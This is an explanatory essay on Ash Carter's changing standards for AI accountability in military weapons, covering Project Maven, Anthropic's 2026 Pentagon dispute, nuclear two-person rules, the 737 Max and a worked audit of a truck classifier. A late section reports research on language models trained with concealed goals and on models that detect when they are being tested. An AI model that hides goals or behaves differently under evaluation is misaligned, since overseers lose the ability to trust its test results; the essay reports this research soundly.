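Carter's position changed most on how much a person must be able to explain. In 2018 he demanded a great deal. When some engineers said that nobody could trace how their AI systems reached a recommendation, Carter replied that he had heard such excuses for almost four decades, usually about features engineers hadn't bothered to include. He said that if they wanted anyone to adopt their algorithm, they "had better make it transparently accountable," even if they had to change the design.

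He kept to this position in 2019. According to the Belfer Center, he said at the "Responsible AI" event in January that transparency should be a design criterion. In June he told Bremmer that people must be able to trace a decision after the machine has made it. He acknowledged that this was "not automatic" in multi-layered algorithms, but expected engineers to build it in.

By the 2020 panel, Carter was less demanding. He said it was often very hard to reconstruct how an algorithm reached its conclusion, although he still thought customers should refuse "black boxes" and require some transparency. His new test was whether a reasonable person would agree that "you made a reasonable effort" to ensure the moral thing was done. A judge, a jury, reporters at a press conference or a political leader might accept that explanation. He warned that this would not always work and that "you don't completely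 get off the hook."

In 2022 Carter called literal transparency "completely impractical," because an AI system makes enormous numbers of tiny calculations. He now wrote that occasional tragic outcomes "are defensible" if developers have carefully used the technical checks he recommended, but he still considered it indefensible to deploy AI without them. He also thought it unreasonable to blame the final vendor or the end user unless someone could show negligence.

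Carter didn't explain or acknowledge the change. He probably came to accept what the engineers had told him about tracing. He became no more patient with engineers in general, since he wrote in the same essay that "it can't be done" usually stops being true once the buyer makes a feature a requirement. By then he was applying this point to ethical safeguards in algorithms, and no longer to a full record of how the algorithms reach their conclusions.

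### The two standards applied to one strike

Suppose a drone's image-recognition software mistakes a truck loaded with irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher. The drone destroys the truck and kills the farmers inside. A commander had authorized attacks on rocket launchers in that area, and the developers had documented careful checks of the software. Investigators recover the image but cannot work out why the software misread it.

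The 2018 and 2022 standards conflict. The drone should not have been in service under the 2018 standard, because nobody can trace the error and Carter had told designers to fix that problem before expecting anyone to use their systems. Under the 2022 standard, the strike is a tragedy that the secretary can defend by showing what the developers did to prevent it.

Carter's 2018 remarks are hard to reconcile with his calling literal transparency impractical four years later. In 2018 he said judges would want "an accounting of human responsibility," which might mean only an account of what people did, and that would fit his later view. But he went on to say that engineers who called tracing impossible should redesign their systems.

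The 2022 standard can also be stricter than the 2018 one. Suppose instead that investigators can trace the error fully and find that nobody had tested the software on farm vehicles. The drone meets the 2018 demand for traceability, but deploying it was indefensible by the 2022 standard. A policy stricter than either would require both traceability and careful checks.

At the press conference, the 2018 secretary could say why the software failed, while the 2022 secretary might only be able to say how hard his department had tried to avoid failure. This is still better than "the machine did it," because he accepts that people had duties and gives others a way to judge whether they met them. But if the checks were superficial, his answer amounts to the same excuse. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether they were, since the Pentagon holds most of the evidence about its own strikes and can classify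 it.

### The builders' share

At Stanford, Joe Felter asked Carter whether a weapon's developers or the people who decide to use it should be liable for harm. "It's going to be a shared responsibility," Carter replied, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute. He added that "at the end of the day, somebody is responsible."

Carter did not say how to divide the responsibility, and sharing it can make the "somebody" harder to find. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands," in which so many people contribute to a system that no one seems responsible for its failure. Most of Carter's remarks would fit a division he never proposed, in which developers answer for the weapon's design and testing, commanders for when and where they use it, and the secretary for adopting it.

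Some Google employees thought their share of the responsibility was a reason not to take part. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. They argued that Google should stay out of the business of war and could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to others. They also doubted assurances that the work would not be used to launch weapons, because the military could easily use it that way later.

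In his August 2018 lecture, Carter imagined what he would tell these employees at a company meeting. He had three arguments:

- His directive governed the Pentagon's use of AI, and the United States "takes its values to the battlefield." But he had just overstated what the directive requires, so the assurance was stronger than the policy behind it.
- Experts like them should help steer the Pentagon. This is his best argument, but it assumes that the Pentagon will let them.
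- They should ask themselves whether they were comfortable working for China's army, because Google worked in China and all of that work was available to the army. He offered no evidence for the second part of this claim. Even if he was right, he had shown only that the employees were inconsistent, and they could have resolved the inconsistency by objecting to both.

Google decided not to renew its Maven contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Asaro recalled asking whether Maven counted as a weapon system, since looking for "things of interest" in drone footage is close to finding targets. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. They also wrote that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national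 security, which is the kind of cooperation Carter had wanted.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already working with the Pentagon when the two fell out in early 2026. On February 26, its chief executive issued *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which stressed the importance of using AI to defend democracies. He wrote that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions," as quoted by the German broadcaster DW, but argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases. The company refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

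The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted either. He said the Pentagon did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement," according to the news site Common Dreams, and called the story "fake." The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use. Anthropic replied that the latest contract language would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will." Fortune (2026) noted that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous."

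Parnell's wording is close to Carter's and has the same weakness, because the Pentagon could keep the promise and still field weapons that choose their own targets.

Critics of military AI only partly sided with Anthropic. As Asaro understood it, the company considered its models too unreliable for such weapons for now, whereas he thinks machines should never make these decisions. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX said on the same podcast that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had not resisted the use of its models in US operations in Venezuela and Iran.

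The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which bars military contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. In August a federal judge in Northern California called this "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Anthropic had a separate, narrower case pending in the federal appeals court in Washington (Fortune, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

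Carter had told the Google employees that they could do more good by working with the Pentagon than by staying out. Anthropic worked with it, tried to limit the use of its models by contract, and ended up on a blacklist. Carter might have replied that he wanted engineers to improve the Pentagon's systems, not to decide how it used them. But then the builders should also bear less of the responsibility, since they would have little say over whom the weapons kill.

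## Building ethics into algorithms, data and applications

By 2022 Carter was willing to defend a tragic error only if developers had made careful technical checks beforehand. He described these checks in the *Daedalus* essay, which divides an AI system into its algorithm, its data and its application (the job people give it). He wrote that accountability must be "good enough" for the purpose, so a weapon needs far more checking than an advertising system.

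### Ethics as a purchasing requirement

Carter wanted engineers to treat ethics as a design goal from the start, like speed or accuracy. He admitted this might take "substantial new conceptual invention." He wanted the federal government to fund basic research, because he expected companies to spend too little on it until something terrible happened. Buyers would add pressure by making ethical features a condition of purchase or one factor in scoring bids.

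These options differ more than he suggested, because a bidder who fails a condition of purchase loses, while one with a poor ethics score can make up for it with a low price. Carter also gave no example of an ethical feature that a contract could specify. Engineers could, for instance, train targeting software to treat mistaking an ambulance for a tank as a much worse error than missing a tank, or to give no answer when an image is unclear. A buyer can test for either feature, but not whether software is "ethical" in general.

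### The nuclear two-person rule

Carter also proposed controls on the design process, modeled on the handling of nuclear weapons. The bombs have coded locks, and according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), the circuits that prepare a bomb for arming will not work until someone enters a code. Anyone who moves or repairs a bomb must also work alongside a second person qualified in the same specialty. Even as secretary, Carter was not allowed to be alone with one. He wanted AI developers to combine design and procedure in the same way, with redundant safeguards and two or more equally qualified checkers.

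The US Air Force requires each member of a two-person team to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure." Detecting mistakes this way is harder with AI. A technician can see a colleague reach for the wrong part, but two engineers watching a model train cannot see it learn to associate rocket launchers with sand, so the second engineer adds little without running separate tests.

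Even with bombs, several checks can fail together. On August 30, 2007, a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six cruise missiles that still had nuclear warheads, though the crews believed they had none. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) recounts that the crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly, and three other groups then did not make their own required checks. Some crews interviewed later did not think "verify" meant physically looking. According to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, the plane's navigator inspected only the correctly disarmed missiles under the other wing. A crew in Louisiana followed the procedure and found the warheads.

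If four independent checkers each miss an error one time in 100, all four will miss it only once in 100 million cases. The crews in North Dakota were not independent, because they all believed the missiles were harmless. AI checkers who all rely on the same test data would have a similar weakness.

Nuclear checks also continue after a weapon enters service. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) requires people, procedures, equipment and software to be formally certified before nuclear operations and routinely evaluated afterwards. AI developers would also need to repeat their checks when they update their software.

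### The Boeing 737 Max

Carter's example of a failed process was the Boeing 737 Max. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a faulty sensor misread the plane's angle to the oncoming air, and flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Carter wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reportedly failed to check the changes to the plane thoroughly. He also blamed the abandonment of an established rule that such software should use two sensor inputs.

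Congressional investigators found much the same, but some of the details are awkward for Carter's proposal. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the plane had two of these sensors but the software relied on one. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, for a military tanker, used at least two. In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorized to do certification work for the FAA asked in an email whether a single sensor failure could affect the software. The FAA later certified the plane with that weakness.

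The checker who asked the right question was qualified but worked for the manufacturer, Boeing. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans for the plane to the company. Carter asked for checkers with equal training and qualifications, but he did not ask that they be independent of the vendor or have the power to stop a project.

After the first crash, the FAA reviewed MCAS and found no "noncompliances," though it never finalized the draft report. The committee's staff concluded that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. An AI company could likewise complete every step of a documented audit and still deliver a dangerous weapon.

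### Trade secrets and AI that checks AI

Vendors do not want to show outsiders their algorithms and data. Carter proposed that the industry agree on standards and the government help certify that companies meet them, since officials already handle competing firms' secrets. This would give inspectors access, but the 737 Max shows that access achieves little if the government leaves the inspecting to the company.

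Carter also told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2020 that he advised companies buying AI to ask whether "dueling teams" had tested it. A team trying to break a system has more reason to find its faults than a second reviewer who signs the same form.

He also suggested using AI to check a system by running it on large numbers of inputs and looking for odd outputs, without anyone having to trace the calculations in between. This should work well for testing consistency. A system that labels a photograph as a tractor should still do so when the photograph is slightly darkened or rotated, and a computer can try millions of such changes.

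Carter called this search "exhaustive," but it cannot be, because even a 100-by-100-pixel grayscale image with 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible versions. The checking AI also needs some way to recognize a wrong answer, and it may make the same mistakes if its developers trained it on the same photographs.

Carter distinguished a cyber attacker who tries openings at random, like a "rat in a maze," from a "jewel thief" who exploits one subtle flaw. Random testing is a good defense against the rat, but an enemy who builds a decoy to fool a particular targeting system is more like the jewel thief.

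### Auditing the data

An ethical audit of data begins with where the data came from and how they were collected. Carter considered some data morally questionable from the start, such as data the Chinese government gathers to control its population. For the rest, he wanted auditors to examine the training data, the data the system will handle in use, and any mismatch between the two.

Labels need attention because a person decided what each picture showed. Auditors should also look for rare or missing cases and for biased or outdated data. According to MIT, Carter warned in 2019 that machines easily amplify "crummy data." By 2022 he allowed that bad data might still provide useful hints, but not a basis for decisions in sensitive uses. He thought AI could help with the checklist but not replace a skeptical person examining the data.

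Carter distrusted two common defenses of data collection, consent and anonymity. Few people understand the full consequences of giving consent, so he thought a company that abuses their data should not be able to use that consent as an excuse. Companies cannot promise true anonymity, because AI can almost always work out who someone is, especially after someone combines two supposedly anonymous databases.

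### Differential privacy

Carter had more confidence in differential privacy, which the Census Bureau uses. He described it as mixing fake data with true data in a measured way. More exactly, it limits how much any one person's record can change the results. A procedure M has this property if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

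The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. At zero, changing any one person's record would not change the probability of any result. Larger values give less privacy.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers answer a survey about illegal drug use. Each secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, while those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user will say "yes" three times in four, and anyone else one time in four. The ratio of these probabilities is three, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" doesn't prove that a soldier used drugs. But if 400 soldiers say "yes," the researchers can estimate the true share of drug users, p, from 0.25 + 0.5p = 0.4, which gives 30%.

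This protects people whose records are in the database, but not a farmer whose truck a weapon misidentifies as a rocket launcher. It can make such errors more likely, because limiting the influence of each record makes it harder for software to learn about rare cases.

### Why advertisers can tolerate errors

Carter argued that consumer internet and advertising companies had led the practical use of AI, and that mistakes cost them little money. In advertising, a false positive means showing an ad to someone who will not buy the product, and a false negative means failing to show it to someone who would.

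In a targeting system, a false positive can kill civilians or friendly troops, and a false negative can let a launcher fire on a town. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, which is easy when only money is at stake. Carter put law enforcement, health care, self-driving vehicles, and decisions about credit, housing and jobs in the same high-scrutiny group as the use of force. He put commerce and parts of finance in a middle group, because companies can often include the cost of errors in their prices.

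### An audit of a truck classifier

Suppose the Pentagon wants to buy software that identifies truck-mounted rocket launchers in drone images. The developers test it on 1,000 launchers and 1,000 other trucks. It flags 950 of the launchers and five of the other trucks, so more than 99% of its alerts are right.

Half the trucks in this test are launchers, but in the area where the Pentagon plans to use the software, only 20 of every 10,000 trucks are. At the same error rates, it will flag 19 of those launchers and about 50 other trucks, so most of its alerts will be wrong.

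The auditors then notice that the test included no farm trucks carrying irrigation pipes, although these make up 5% of the other trucks in the area. They collect photographs of these trucks and find that the software flags 30% of them, which raises the number of false alerts to about 197. The developers retrain the software to flag trucks less readily. It now flags only 0.1% of other trucks, but it detects 80% of launchers instead of 95%.

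| | Launchers flagged | Other trucks flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 950 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 | 99% |
| In the field, at the test's error rates | 19 of 20 | 50 of 9,980 | 28% |
| In the field, counting pipe trucks | 19 of 20 | 197 of 9,980 | 9% |
| In the field, after retraining | 16 of 20 | 10 of 9,980 | 62% |

Carter's audit would probably have found the pipe trucks, since he told auditors to look for cases that the data barely covered. It might also have found wrong labels, or a mismatch between training photographs from a dry test range and a muddy battlefield. He did not mention base rates (how common the targets really are). An auditor who compared only how the trucks looked in the two datasets could miss the largest fall in the table.

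Other problems would probably remain after the audit. The auditors may not think of every harmless vehicle that looks like a launcher, and the enemy may start hiding launchers under farm equipment after the tests end. The software may also correctly identify a launcher parked beside a hospital, where an attack could still be unlawful. Even the 0.1% error rate is hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, testers would need to run the software on about 3,000 representative images of other trucks without a single false alert.

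The figures also support Carter's point that the application matters. If analysts use the software as it was before retraining to choose which images to examine, they check 216 alerts instead of 10,000 trucks and lose a few minutes on each false alert. If a drone fires at every alert, it destroys 197 harmless trucks. Carter ruled out "inherently immoral purposes" but did not say how many errors would make an otherwise lawful use unacceptable.

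### Does AI defy moral examination?

Carter concluded that AI "is not impenetrable" and that people can still tell right from wrong in its use. Part of this claim is that old moral principles apply to new technology, as the principles of just war applied to nuclear weapons. The truck example supports this, because people don't need a new moral theory to object to bombing farmers. But people must also be able to learn enough about a system to apply those principles, which depends on how well testing and inspection work.

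In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The experiment covered one model with one planted flaw, but it supports Carter's view that certifiers need to see what vendors keep secret, and it suggests that checking inputs and outputs may not be enough.

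Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace how a model reached its answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tested. This result fits Carter's 2022 view that such tracing is "usually impossible" better than his 2018 demand that engineers make it possible.

Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. This might be a problem for a targeting system built on a language model, though not for a simple truck classifier.

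### Does ethical design cost a military advantage?

Carter doubted that China or other potential enemies would observe the same moral limits as the United States. He thought this would not put the United States at a disadvantage, because "good engineering design can accommodate both high performance and good ethics."

Audrey Kurth Cronin of American University had raised a difficulty with this view at the 2020 panel, pointing out that AI with built-in human control may be slower than an adversary's AI. She asked what political force, short of a major accident, could match the pressures of military competition and commercial interest. Carter called the question "really incisive" and replied that government, at its best, lets people do good things that markets will not. He answered her question about political force only in general terms and did not address speed.

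Carter's 2022 claim is convincing for work done before a battle. Better labels and wider testing do not slow a weapon in combat, and a military that stops mistaking farm trucks for launchers wastes fewer missiles. Testing can delay a weapon's deployment, though Carter hoped AI checkers would shorten the delay.

During a battle, however, restraint can put people in danger. The more cautious truck software misses four launchers in 20 instead of one, and those launchers may kill people. Having a person review each alert gives the enemy time to act. Carter could say that ethics imposes little burden partly because he had already rejected one of the most burdensome safeguards, human approval of every attack.

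Carter might have argued instead that the United States could tolerate the drawbacks because it has advantages over China that don't depend on having the fastest AI. At the same panel, he listed the country's advantages as higher military spending, decades of accumulated equipment, officers with recent combat experience, and allies.

In the essay, Carter also dismissed the idea that China's larger population would give it better AI by providing more data. He said China had three times the population of the United States (it has more than four times), but that he knew of no AI that was qualitatively better because it had three times as much data. He expected China to excel in "the AI of totalitarianism," which he did not consider enviable. To keep the United States ahead, he recommended limits on sensitive exports, more research funding, and a technology network that includes most of the rest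 of the world.

Common rules could reduce the disadvantage of keeping a slow safeguard, if rivals keep it too. In February 2020, Carter and three other former defense secretaries called for the United States to lead the global discussion of AI standards with its allies, especially standards for war. They complained in Defense One's *America Must Shape the World’s AI Norms — or Dictators Will* (2020) that the United States had let China begin shaping the discussion. Breaking Defense's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025) made a similar complaint about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had largely sidestepped rules for military use.
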